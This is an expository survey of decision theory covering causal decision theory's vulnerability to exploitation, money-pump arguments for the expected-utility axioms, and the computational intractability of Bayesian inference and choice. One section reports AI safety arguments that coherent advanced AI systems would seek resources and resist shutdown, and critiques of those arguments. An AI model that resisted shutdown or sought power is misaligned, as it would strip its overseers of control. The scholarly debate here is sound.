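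The seller does not need an accuracy of 0.75 to make money, which weakens the objection causal theorists may raise that nobody could predict a buyer well enough. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. According to CDT, at least one box is then worth at least 5 cents more than its price, though buyers lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a website whose program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

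A buyer who made himself unpredictable by tossing a coin between the boxes would profit, since he would find the money at least half the time. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above buying the box that looks better, so a buyer can follow the theory and never toss one. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing would then *cause* a loss, so by CDT he should choose without the coin, and she can exploit him as before.

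A bolder defence is that the buyer is right to buy. At least one box is always full, so a friend who could see inside would always want him to buy something. His misfortune is that he tends to pick the wrong box. Lewis defended two-boxers similarly. But two-boxers never had a way to get the million, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar. The seller also has a reason to seek him out, since she profits from every causal theorist she can predict.

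Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that if he refuses, he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so if he follows CDT, he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, which he could have kept by refusing both offers. A buyer who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, which suggests that the problem is Tuesday's choice.

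Causal theorists accept a similar change of mind in Newcomb's problem, where they advise committing to one box before the predictor examines the chooser but taking both afterwards. The examination ends her influence on the prediction, but in the buyer's case the prediction is already fixed on Monday, and he learns nothing new about it by Tuesday. The only change is that he treats the purchase first as an event to predict and then as a choice to make. Joyce used the same change to explain why the man in Damascus would buy the coin early but not late.

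### Repairing the causal theory

Damascus is plausibly a dilemma in which no choice is rational, because the man has equal reason to regret going to either city. That is much less plausible for the boxes, because the buyer can decline at no cost. In Paul's case, CDT ranks pressing and refraining equally at the end of his deliberation, so anyone who wants to say that he must refrain needs a rule besides maximising causal expected utility.

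Egan complained that CDT holds fixed the agent's initial views about what causes what. An obvious remedy, evaluating each act by the views she would have after choosing it, turns Lewis's formula into Jeffrey's evidential one. It does so by replacing P(K), the credence in a dependency hypothesis, with P(K | A). Melissa Fusco, in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, draws the same conclusion for the version of CDT that uses conditionals, from a result that Gibbard and Harper proved in 1978. A causal theorist therefore has to be more selective in using the information that a choice provides.

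Gallow proposed a way to do this in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. An agent should ignore news that the world is already good, but consider news about how much good her act would do. When she has two acts to choose from, she considers how much better or worse each would be than the other, given that she chooses it. If Paul presses, he can expect to be 89 worse off than if he had refrained. If he refrains, he gives up an expected gain of only 4.5, so he should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, the second box adds $1,000 either way, so the agent still takes both boxes.

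The same comparison does not protect the buyer. If he buys a box, he can expect to be 25 cents worse off than if he had declined. If he declines, both boxes are full with a probability of at least 0.75, so he gives up at least $1.25. Comparing the two acts in this way favours buying. (There are three acts in all, and causal theorists such as David Barnett and Abelard Podgorski have proposed other ways to compare acts when there are more than two.)

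Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a version of CDT that evaluates whole policies. On Monday, a policy of buying nothing is better than paying to cancel the sale, so the buyer keeps his 20 cents, but he still buys a box on Tuesday and loses money on average. This version also gives odd results in other cases. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines her on Friday, and she chooses between the boxes on Saturday. If she must follow the policy she would have committed to on Thursday, she takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would be on Saturday, and she would take both boxes.

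Their other suggestion is to give the buyer imprecise credences and the worst-case rule. If the first box is probably empty on some of his probability functions and the second is probably empty on others, each purchase has a negative expected value on some function, so he declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better by $1,000 on every function. The rule also gives plausible answers in the earlier cases. If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath runs from 0.05 to 0.9, the worst case for pressing is −89, so he refrains. If q runs from 0.1 to 0.9 for the man in Damascus, the worst case is 1 for each city and 5 for the coin, so he will pay up to 4 for the coin.

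Elga's argument against imprecise credences assumed that a rational agent never refuses both of two opposite bets. Here a buyer who always buys one of the boxes loses money to the seller, which gives some support to letting him refuse both. But this repair works only while the buyer's credences stay spread out. If he knows that he follows the worst-case rule, he can work out that he will decline and that the seller has probably predicted this. He should then be at least 75 per cent confident that each box is full, and he should buy one by the same rule.

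## From 1988: whether an agent that breaks the axioms must lose

Oesterheld and Conitzer tested causal decision theory by asking whether a seller could take money from people who follow it. Defenders of expected utility ask the same question about people who break the axioms. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off than making none. If breaking an axiom always exposes an agent to a money pump, even someone who does not find the axiom obvious has a reason to obey it. Whether an agent that breaks an axiom is exposed depends largely on how it treats options it has already turned down.

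### A dean with three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022) retells it with prices in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A new professor has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The dean also offers an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. She pays to change from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

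The professor loses money because she treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers. She can see that if she takes the associate professorship, she will then pay to return to the full professorship and will have spent $60 in all. If she stops at the assistant professorship, she will have spent only $20 and will hold a post she prefers to the full professorship. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

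Later versions work against an agent who looks ahead. In one that Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published in 2020, the dean asks for money at the start. The professor again holds the full professorship, and the offers stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. She may pay $20 to keep the full professorship.
2. If she refuses, she may exchange it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. If she refuses again, she may exchange it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

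At the third offer she would take the assistant professorship. So at the second she is choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and would take the associate. At the first she is choosing between the associate professorship and the full professorship less $20, so she pays the $20. She could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers. If small changes in price don't alter her preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay more than a million dollars.

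A known weakness of reasoning backwards is that it can depend on what an agent would do after a choice she should not have made, when she may have little reason to trust her own judgement. Gustafsson avoids this because the recommended choice ends the series. He assumes only that the professor stays rational, and expects to, at any offer she can reach without a mistake. If she could reach the third offer without a mistake, she would accept it, which would make refusing the second a mistake. The same reasoning then rules out refusing the first.

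Ahmed suggested in 2017 that people with circular preferences could refuse any option that might lead to a result they would never pick from the full list. The full professorship less $20 is such a result, since the list also contains the full professorship for free. The professor then keeps her $20 but ends up as an associate professor, which she likes less than paying for the full professorship. Others, including Buchak, object that keeping the contract for free is not really open to her at the start, because she cannot control what she will do at the third offer. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible, given her preferences. But he concludes that those preferences are at fault, because they prevent her from keeping the contract for free. His argument is convincing against circular preferences, which few people want to defend, but independence is more controversial.

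### Hammond's decision trees

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that anyone who chooses consistently in decision trees must obey independence. A decision tree sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur. Hammond held that only consequences should matter, so an agent should end up with the same lottery in any two trees that offer the same lotteries. He also held that her choice at any point should depend only on the part of the tree still ahead.

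Suppose she prefers A to B. In one tree, a chance event with probability p leads to a choice between A and B, and otherwise she gets C. If she reaches the choice, only A and B are still possible, so she takes A. This tree therefore gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. In another tree, she chooses at the outset between that lottery and one that yields B with probability p and C otherwise. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so she must again end up with the one that contains A, as independence requires.

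The crucial assumption, which decision theorists call separability, is that what might have happened earlier must not affect a choice now. By the time she chooses between A and B, she has escaped C, and Hammond requires her to choose as if C had never been possible.

Given separability, a trader can also profit from someone who breaks independence. Suppose a woman would rather have $1 million for certain than toss a coin for $3 million, but would rather have a one-in-three chance of $3 million than a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of letting her toss the coin, so her overall chance of $3 million is one in three. A trader makes her two offers.

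```
First offer
 |-- pay $1,000 --> keep the ticket; no further offers
 |
 |-- refuse --> draw
                 |-- 1/3 --> nothing
                 |
                 |-- 2/3 --> second offer
                              |-- accept --> $1 million
                              |-- refuse --> coin toss for $3 million
```

She foresees that she would take the sure million at the second offer, so refusing the first would give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the ticket to that chance even after paying $1,000, so she pays to avoid her own later choice. If she had refused both offers, she would have had the same ticket and been $1,000 better off however the draw and the coin came out.

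### Past risks and past plans

Machina rejected separability in 1989. He described a mother with one treat that she cannot divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Abigail wins the toss. If only what lies ahead mattered, the mother would face the same choice again and would want to toss again. Instead she gives Abigail the treat, and it seems rational for her to take into account that Benjamin had his chance.

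On Machina's view, someone who breaks independence can treat past risks in the same way. By the time the trader makes his second offer, the woman has run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. That risk was part of the gamble she preferred, so she may keep the coin toss. If she knows she will keep it, she has no reason to pay the $1,000.

Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it through favouritism. Once the outcomes include this difference, the example no longer supports Machina. But the woman with the ticket cares only about money, and the risk she has already taken can no longer affect how much she gets. This is the earlier dispute about whether outcomes should include regret, now applied after the draw. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about how a prize compares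 with what might have happened is unlikely to stop caring once the draw is over.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another way out, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even when she would have chosen differently without the plan. The woman with the ticket plans to refuse both offers, and does. No other plan gives her anything she ranked higher at the outset.

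Gustafsson asks how the agent can keep to her plan when the second offer comes. If she still prefers the sure million, refusing it goes against her preference, and the plan now achieves nothing she wants. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she escapes the argument only by giving up the preferences it was meant to criticise. The plan might instead leave her unable to accept, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But the original decision tree gave her no such option, and if it had, the price could have made the option unattractive. She might also value keeping to a plan for its own sake, but he sees nothing rational in that once her reasons for adopting the plan no longer hold.

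These replies are strong if only the options ahead matter, but McClennen and Machina deny this. Anyone who grants separability and Hammond's other assumption can already derive independence as he does, without the trader. The trader example adds a loss that the woman recognises by her own standards. Buchak's risk-weighting agents also break independence, so her defenders must either accept that these agents will make payments of this kind or let past plans or past risks count in later choices.

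### An argument for each axiom

Gustafsson tries to defend all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He assumes separability throughout, and also that the agent knows every offer in advance and reasons backwards. He first rules out circular preferences, then defends the axioms in an order that lets each argument use the conclusions of earlier ones.

| Axiom | Other axioms the argument uses | What the agent gives up |
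|---|---|---|
| Completeness | none | a fee for something it could have kept free |
| Transitivity | completeness | the same |
| Independence | completeness and transitivity | the same |
| Continuity | all three | a fee in return for almost nothing |

Preferences can break transitivity without forming a circle of strict preferences. Someone with a sweet tooth may not taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but still prefer three to one. If a penny is enough to break a tie, charging a penny for each extra lump turns these preferences into a circle. She then prefers three lumps for two pence to one free, one free to two for a penny, and two for a penny to three for two pence. Gustafsson admits that the tie-breaking step assumes part of what he wants to prove, so he gives a second argument that uses gambles instead.

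The argument from the tree with the ticket assumes neither completeness nor transitivity, but it applies only to someone who prefers A to B and reverses that preference when both are mixed with C. The full independence axiom also rules out indifference between the mixtures, and the argument for independence uses the other axioms to exclude that case.

Allais's subjects need not have reversed their preferences in this direct way, so Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Let A be the sure million, B its riskier rival, C the 11 per cent chance of a million, and D the 10 per cent chance of five million. Someone with the usual answers prefers A to B and D to C. Suppose she will get C if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After heads she will pay a little to exchange C for D, and after tails she will pay a little to exchange B for A. But before the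 toss, her overall chances are the same with or without these exchanges: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. She foresees that she will pay for no improvement, so she pays a smaller fee at the start to avoid the later offers. She could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

The same method works for Ellsberg's urn. Someone who gets the bet on red or yellow after heads, and the bet on black after tails, has an even chance of $100 whatever colour is drawn. She will pay to exchange these bets for black or yellow after heads and red after tails, which give her the same chance.

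Gustafsson's argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. If she holds a gamble that will almost certainly give her two bars but otherwise kills her, she will pay a fixed sum to remove the danger, however small it is. A trader can therefore charge her the same sum for removing an ever smaller risk. But she still gets something for her money, and Gustafsson accepts that some preferences that violate continuity never lead to a sure loss. The robot that Benavoli and colleagues designed to put obedience before its tasks also seems safe from a sure loss, since it would never pick a plan that is worse on one of these counts and no better on the other.

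### Trading down through a gap

The argument for completeness matters most, because the arguments for the other three axioms use its conclusion. Gustafsson's argument is directed against an agent who compares two options and still finds neither at least as good as the other. An agent can satisfy completeness without having already compared every pair of options. Gustafsson likens such an agent to a calculator, which can work out any sum someone enters without having stored every sum.

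The musician who could not rank playing in an orchestra against practising law is such an agent. Suppose she holds an orchestra contract with a $1,000 bonus. A trader offers her a law job in exchange, and she accepts, since she has no preference between them. He then offers her the orchestra job without the bonus. She has no preference between that and law either, so she may accept again. If she does, she has lost $1,000, though neither exchange went against her preferences.

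Her preferences don't require her to make both exchanges, and the trader may only end up swapping one job for another. Gustafsson argues that if she does make both, the first was the mistake, because it might lead to something worse than she had and could not lead to anything she preferred. A cautious agent would refuse it for that reason. He then constructs a series of four offers in which this caution costs her money. The series ends when she accepts an offer, and if she refuses all four, she keeps the orchestra contract and its bonus.

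1. Pay $100 to keep the contract.
2. Pay $200 to keep the contract.
3. Exchange the contract for the law job.
4. Exchange the contract for the law job and a bill for $100.

At the fourth offer she might choose either way, since $100 does not settle her comparison of the careers. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave her with law and a bill, which is worse than law alone, and could not get her anything she prefers to law. Being cautious, she would accept law. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between law and the orchestra less $200, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $200 instead of $100, and could not get her anything she prefers to the orchestra less $100. So she accepts the first offer and pays $100 for a contract she could have kept.

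*Absolutist AI* (2023) cites Gustafsson's discussion for the claim that agents with incomplete preferences may, but need not, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by their own preferences than another available to them. That is true of the musician's two exchanges, but the longer series is meant to show that a cautious agent must follow a dominated strategy if separability holds.

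### Refusing anything worse than a rejected option

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that prevents both losses. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once the musician has exchanged the orchestra and its bonus for law, she will not take the orchestra without the bonus.

In the longer series, she will not accept the law job with a bill after refusing it without one, or pay $200 after refusing to pay $100. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the orchestra contract and its full bonus or the law job. Neither is worse to her than paying $100, and the contract with its full bonus is better, so the cautious choice is now to refuse.

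Thornley also showed that the policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees every offer. Suppose the policy left her only Z, which she liked less than Y, because it ruled out Y after she had turned down something she liked more, X. By transitivity, she would also like Z less than X. She would then have given up X for a choice between two things she liked less, which an agent with foresight would not have done.

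The policy has drawbacks. The musician has to remember what she has turned down, and two people with the same preferences and options may have to choose differently because of their histories. Elga objected to this dependence on history when he imagined Sally considering a bet with and without having refused another. The guarantee also fails if offers come as a surprise. Suppose the musician gave up the orchestra and its bonus for law, and the law firm unexpectedly closes. She can now join the orchestra without the bonus or take a teaching job that she cannot rank against either orchestra contract. The policy rules out the orchestra, even though refusing it would not get the bonus back.

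Gustafsson had already criticised the similar policy of keeping to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. He sees nothing irrational about accepting law with a bill at the last offer, because law without one is no longer available by then. But his own position is also awkward, because he holds that the musician should refuse to exchange the orchestra and its bonus for law even if she is certain that she would then keep the law job. A policy she can follow without giving up anything she prefers is enough to show that a person with gaps in her preferences need not lose money, even if rationality doesn't require her to follow it.

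### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on AI safety have used these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a large family of "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. One example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, but does not buy a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such change would save more lives, his choices fit a single price for a life, apart from complications with projects too large for his budget. People concluded from results like this that sufficiently advanced AI systems would maximise expected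 utility, and would probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

Thornley's main claim was that no theorem proves that an agent that breaks the axioms must lose. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences fit a utility function, but they are not about losses. Another well-known result is about losses, but it restricts credences, not preferences. For example, someone whose credence is 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails will pay $1.30 for two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails, and will get only $1 back. A theorem from statistics links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps concern both losses and preferences, but they depend on disputable assumptions such as separability, so he counted them as arguments and not theorems.

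The administrator's single aim likewise gives him a complete ranking from the start. If he could not rank saving children against saving old people, a budget that wasted nothing might still be consistent with some rate of exchange between the two. But that rate would describe the budget he happened to pick, and he could have picked another without making a mistake.

Some critics welcomed Thornley's case against completeness but objected to his charge that everyone who had cited coherence theorems was wrong, because they thought he was arguing over a word. He replied that people could use the term as they liked, but should not say that a theorem states something it does not. Another critic complained that his counterexamples were like rocks, which nobody can exploit because they want nothing. This is a fair objection to counting indifference to everything as a success, but it does not apply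 to the musician, who wants the bonus and can follow a policy that never trades it away for nothing.

Thornley went too far, though, in suggesting that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps establish none of the other axioms. Neither the dean's offers against circular preferences nor the tree with the ticket assumes completeness. Given separability, those arguments still count against circular preferences and outright reversals. An agent can avoid both and still have incomplete preferences, for example if it prefers one option to another only when several utility functions all rank the first higher.

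Recent papers appeal to competition as well as to theorems. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended coherence arguments as describing a pressure on AI systems. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem, but gives a separate reason to expect real agents to fit it. Agents with intransitive preferences pay to trade in circles and end up poorer, so competition may select for agents that behave like maximisers. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a number. His trading example gives agents a reason to avoid circular preferences, but an agent with incomplete preferences has no obvious competitive reason to complete them if its policy already prevents losses.

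An agent can also avoid losses without taking every gain. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says competition explains why nobody can pump resources out of the systems that control those resources. The other also expects very powerful AI systems not to pass up free valuables. Elga's agent who refuses both bets on the weather passes up a sure $5 but loses no money. Gustafsson treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not forgoing a sure gain, because some endless series of offers force even an expected utility maximiser to forgo one.

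It is also uncertain how strongly training pushes AI systems towards the axioms. *Absolutist AI* describes a system in which one module seeks reward and another vetoes any act too likely to violate a duty. This system does not fit the coherence arguments' assumption that an agent learns only from the value of outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality does not require coherence, and that practical and computational limits might keep even advanced systems from obeying the axioms.

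Papers from 2025 still disagree about what to call an agent with gaps in its preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, defines "coherent" preferences as complete and transitive ones, because they lack internal contradiction. The musician's preferences are incoherent by that definition, although they contain no contradiction and need not lead her to a loss. Benavoli and colleagues hold that a person with such gaps can be fully rational.

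## From 1990: whether expected utility can be approximated

The professor and the musician in the money-pump arguments foresee every offer and reason backwards through all of them. Real agents often can't, as Simon and Good had stressed. Defenders of expected utility can reply that a limited agent should come as close to the rule as it can. Since 1990 computer scientists have proved that for some problems even coming close is intractable. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which methods that need little computation do well, and for standards that a limited reasoner could meet.

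### Easy to check, hard to find

A host is choosing whom to invite from a list of twenty people, subject to conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Cal comes". Checking whether a proposed guest list meets every condition takes moments, but finding one that does may mean trying a large share of the 1,048,576 possible lists. Each additional person doubles the number of possible lists. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem.

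Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. For a hundred people, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists accept the conjecture that none exists, written P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, and many guest lists are easy to settle.

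### Probabilities that take too long to compute

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs probabilities that take account of her evidence. Forty yes-or-no questions have over a trillion combinations of answers, too many for her to hold a credence in each. A Bayesian network describes such credences compactly, using an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. If no variable has more than three incoming arrows, forty yes-or-no variables need at most 320 numbers.

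Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a network can encode a satisfiability problem. For example, a network could have twenty fair coins that decide which of the host's twenty people come, and another variable that is true if the resulting list meets every condition. The probability that this variable is true is above zero only if an acceptable list exists.

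If only one list is acceptable, the probability is about one in a million, and an agent could round it to zero with little harm. But approximating probabilities is also hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed distance of the correct conditional probability, for any distance below one half. Answering 0.5 to every question is never wrong by more than one half, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than that.

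This can happen when the evidence is improbable. Suppose a reliable friend tells the agent that either twenty coins produced an acceptable list or forty other coins all landed heads. If no acceptable list exists, the forty coins must have landed heads, and her credence that the twenty coins produced an acceptable list should be 0. If even one exists, the twenty coins had at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, against about one in a trillion for forty heads, so her credence should be above 0.999999. She can therefore work out whether an acceptable list exists from any estimate of this credence that is off by less than one half, or from a correct decision on a single even-odds bet that the twenty coins produced an acceptable list.

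If she had no evidence, she could get a good estimate by tossing simulated coins many times and counting how often the variable came out true. The number of trials would depend only on the accuracy she wanted. Once she has evidence, she must discard every trial that does not fit it. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, points out that the number of trials then also depends on how probable the evidence was beforehand. If the friend's report had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, she keeps about one trial in a million.

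### Restricting the problem

Many psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner know that exact calculation is intractable, but say that the mind approximates it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, object that this claim has no mathematical support. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation of some observations. Finding that explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

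Modellers often see their approximate algorithms run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that those algorithms succeed on a subset of inputs for which the problem is tractable, whereas the theory claims to cover all inputs. The modeller therefore has to say which inputs the mind faces and show that the problem is tractable for them. Several restrictions are known to help:

- The network has a small tree-width, which roughly means that it is nearly a tree, and each variable has few possible values. Exact calculation is then tractable as well.
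- The evidence was not too improbable beforehand, so simulation does not discard too many trials.
- The agent has observed few variables, and no conditional probability is extreme. Dagum and Luby found a fast randomised algorithm for this case in 1997.

The host's network has extreme probabilities because the coins determine for certain whether the list meets the conditions. Credences about weather or health may well not involve such strict rules, but credences about mathematics, contracts or how a computer program works usually have to. The prospects for approximating expected utility are therefore much better in some subjects than in others.

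### Deciding one thing at a time

Even when the probabilities are easy to work out, an agent who has many decisions to make at once may be unable to find the best combination. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks what an agent can do if it must both obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and finish in a reasonable time.

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers, such as an investor's income from each of n assets. The agent chooses from menus of lotteries over these outcomes. Some menus offer two lotteries. Others, called product menus, let her choose separately for each asset, so forty assets with two options each give her over a trillion combinations. Camara calls her rational if her choices from every menu maximise the expectation of a single continuous utility function. Her choices are tractable if an algorithm can produce them in a time that grows at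 most polynomially with the length of the menu's description.

Camara's first theorem concerns agents for whom the assets are interchangeable. If P ≠ NP, which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed in a 2018 poll he cites, such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if her utility is a sum of separate terms:

u(x) = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ).

She can maximise a sum of this kind by picking the best option for each asset separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

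The host's problem shows why expected utility can be hard to maximise with other utility functions. Each invitation becomes a choice between two lotteries, one for "comes" and one for "stays away". Chance picks one of the host's conditions, and each chosen lottery pays a prize if its invitation decision satisfies that condition. An agent who wants a prize but has no use for more than one must satisfy as many conditions as possible to maximise her expected utility, which is NP-hard even if each condition mentions only two people. Camara proves that a suitable menu of this kind exists for every utility function that treats the assets alike but is not a sum of separate terms.

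This rules out Bernoulli's logarithm for someone who cares about her total income. A function of the total splits into separate terms only if it is a straight line, so an investor who cares only about the total can make rational and tractable choices only if she is indifferent to risk. She could use a sum of curved functions, one for each asset, but she would then prefer a dollar from each of two assets to two dollars from one, even though the total is the same.

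The later theorems drop the assumption that the assets are interchangeable. Suppose someone must choose between Los Angeles and Chicago and decide whether to buy each of twenty items, such as snow boots and swimsuits. Each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchases. She can decide each purchase on its own for each city, then compare the two resulting plans instead of all 2,097,152 combinations. Camara calls methods like this dynamic choice bracketing, and proves that they are the only way to be both rational and tractable.

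For this he needs a stronger conjecture, that satisfiability takes close to exponential time even with some helpful information prepared in advance. If it holds, the utility function can contain only limited connections between decisions. These connections form a graph with a point for each decision, where two points are joined unless the utility function splits into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. Deleting points and merging joined ones can reduce this graph to one in which every point is joined to every other. The number of points in the largest graph of this kind must grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

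Camara's *Tractable Choice* answers two objections to applying complexity theory to human choice. The first is that humans are not the computing machines the theory describes. He replies that if a person could reliably make the choices he classes as intractable, we could use her to solve problems that have defeated everyone else. The second is that complexity theorists worry too much about worst cases. He replies that an algorithm that chooses well 99 per cent of the time may be perfectly sensible, but is not rational by the standard definition, which allows no exceptions. Both replies are good. But his theorems apply to a way of choosing across all menus, and he acknowledges that they imply nothing about any single menu, because an algorithm could have memorised the best choice from it. They therefore can't show that a particular choice was beyond someone's powers.

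### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent who obeys the axioms in a tractable way may do very badly by her own standards. An example adapted from one of Camara's proofs shows how. Someone faces 98 decisions about a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn at random. In each decision, she can bet either on the ticket with the same number as the decision (ticket 1 in the first, ticket 2 in the second, and so on) or that ticket 99 or 100 will be drawn. The same draw settles every bet, each winning bet pays 1, and her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

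| Way of choosing | Bets | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treat each decision separately | tickets 99 and 100 every time | 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20 |
| Take account of earlier bets | tickets 99 and 100 once, then 97 single tickets | 0.02 + 0.97 = 0.99 |

When each decision is considered separately, a bet on two tickets looks twice as good as a bet on one. But 98 bets on the same two tickets all win or lose together, and because of the square root, winning 98 times as much is worth only about 10 times as much to her. The other method, which computer scientists call greedy, also takes one decision at a time but counts what the earlier bets would yield. After the first bet on tickets 99 and 100, repeating it adds only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while a bet on a new ticket adds 0.01. With ten thousand tickets and 9,998 decisions, treating the decisions separately gives her about 2 per cent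 of the expected utility she would get from the greedy method.

Camara proves that, for a large class of goals including this one, every rational and tractable way of choosing guarantees a share of the best possible expected utility that falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible expected utility, provided that more winnings never make the agent worse off and that each addition is worth less the more she already has. It violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones.

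The "at least half" figure depends on where the zero of utility lies, which the axioms leave arbitrary. Camara assigns zero utility to receiving nothing. Another of his arguments avoids this problem by combining any rational and tractable method with the greedy one. The combined method runs both, calculates the expected utility of each result, and keeps the better. It is still tractable, never worse than the rational method, and sometimes better. It violates the axioms because no single utility function explains its choices across all menus.

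This result is a serious challenge to anyone who defends expected utility through the axioms. The agent in the example always wants to maximise expected utility, and we judge both methods by how much of it they deliver. An unlimited agent can pursue that goal and choose consistently, but the two can conflict for a limited agent, and it is hard to see why she should give up most of what she wants for the sake of consistency.

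### A forecast too hard to read

Camara's agent has a huge number of combinations to search. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, removes that source of difficulty by fixing the possible states, acts, prior credences and utilities, so that only the evidence changes. The agent receives a signal and a full description of the process that generated it, as an investor might understand how a firm's accounts lead to its public statements. She has to work out the probability of the signal in each state from that description.

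Suppose the walker's forecast comes from a program whose code she can read. Her utilities are 5 for carrying an umbrella, 10 for staying dry without one, and 1 for getting wet, all positive because Liu's measure requires it. Assuming P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP, Liu proves that no polynomial-time method always picks the act with the highest expected utility, unless one act is best in every state. The result holds even if the program can give only two signals, such as a beep or silence. A tiny difference in how often it beeps in rain and in fine weather can determine which act is best, and she may be unable to calculate that difference in time.

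Accepting a lower guarantee does not make the problem gradually easier. If she always takes the umbrella, she gets at least half of the best possible expected utility whatever the signal, because 5 is half of 10. But according to Liu's second theorem, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even 51 per cent after every signal. The proof again uses satisfiability. Suppose the program beeps in rain if a random guest list meets one set of conditions, and in fine weather if it meets another. When only one set can be met, a beep reveals the weather. A method that guarantees 51 per cent must leave the umbrella at home if the beep proves that the weather is fine. So if the method takes the umbrella, the fine-weather set is not the only one that can be met, and we can discard that set without changing the answer to whether at least one set can be met. Repeating this step solves the satisfiability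 problem.

Adding 100 to every utility changes none of her preferences, but it raises what ignoring the signal guarantees from half to about 96 per cent. The percentages therefore mean little in themselves, but the difficulty still jumps suddenly no matter where we set the zero.

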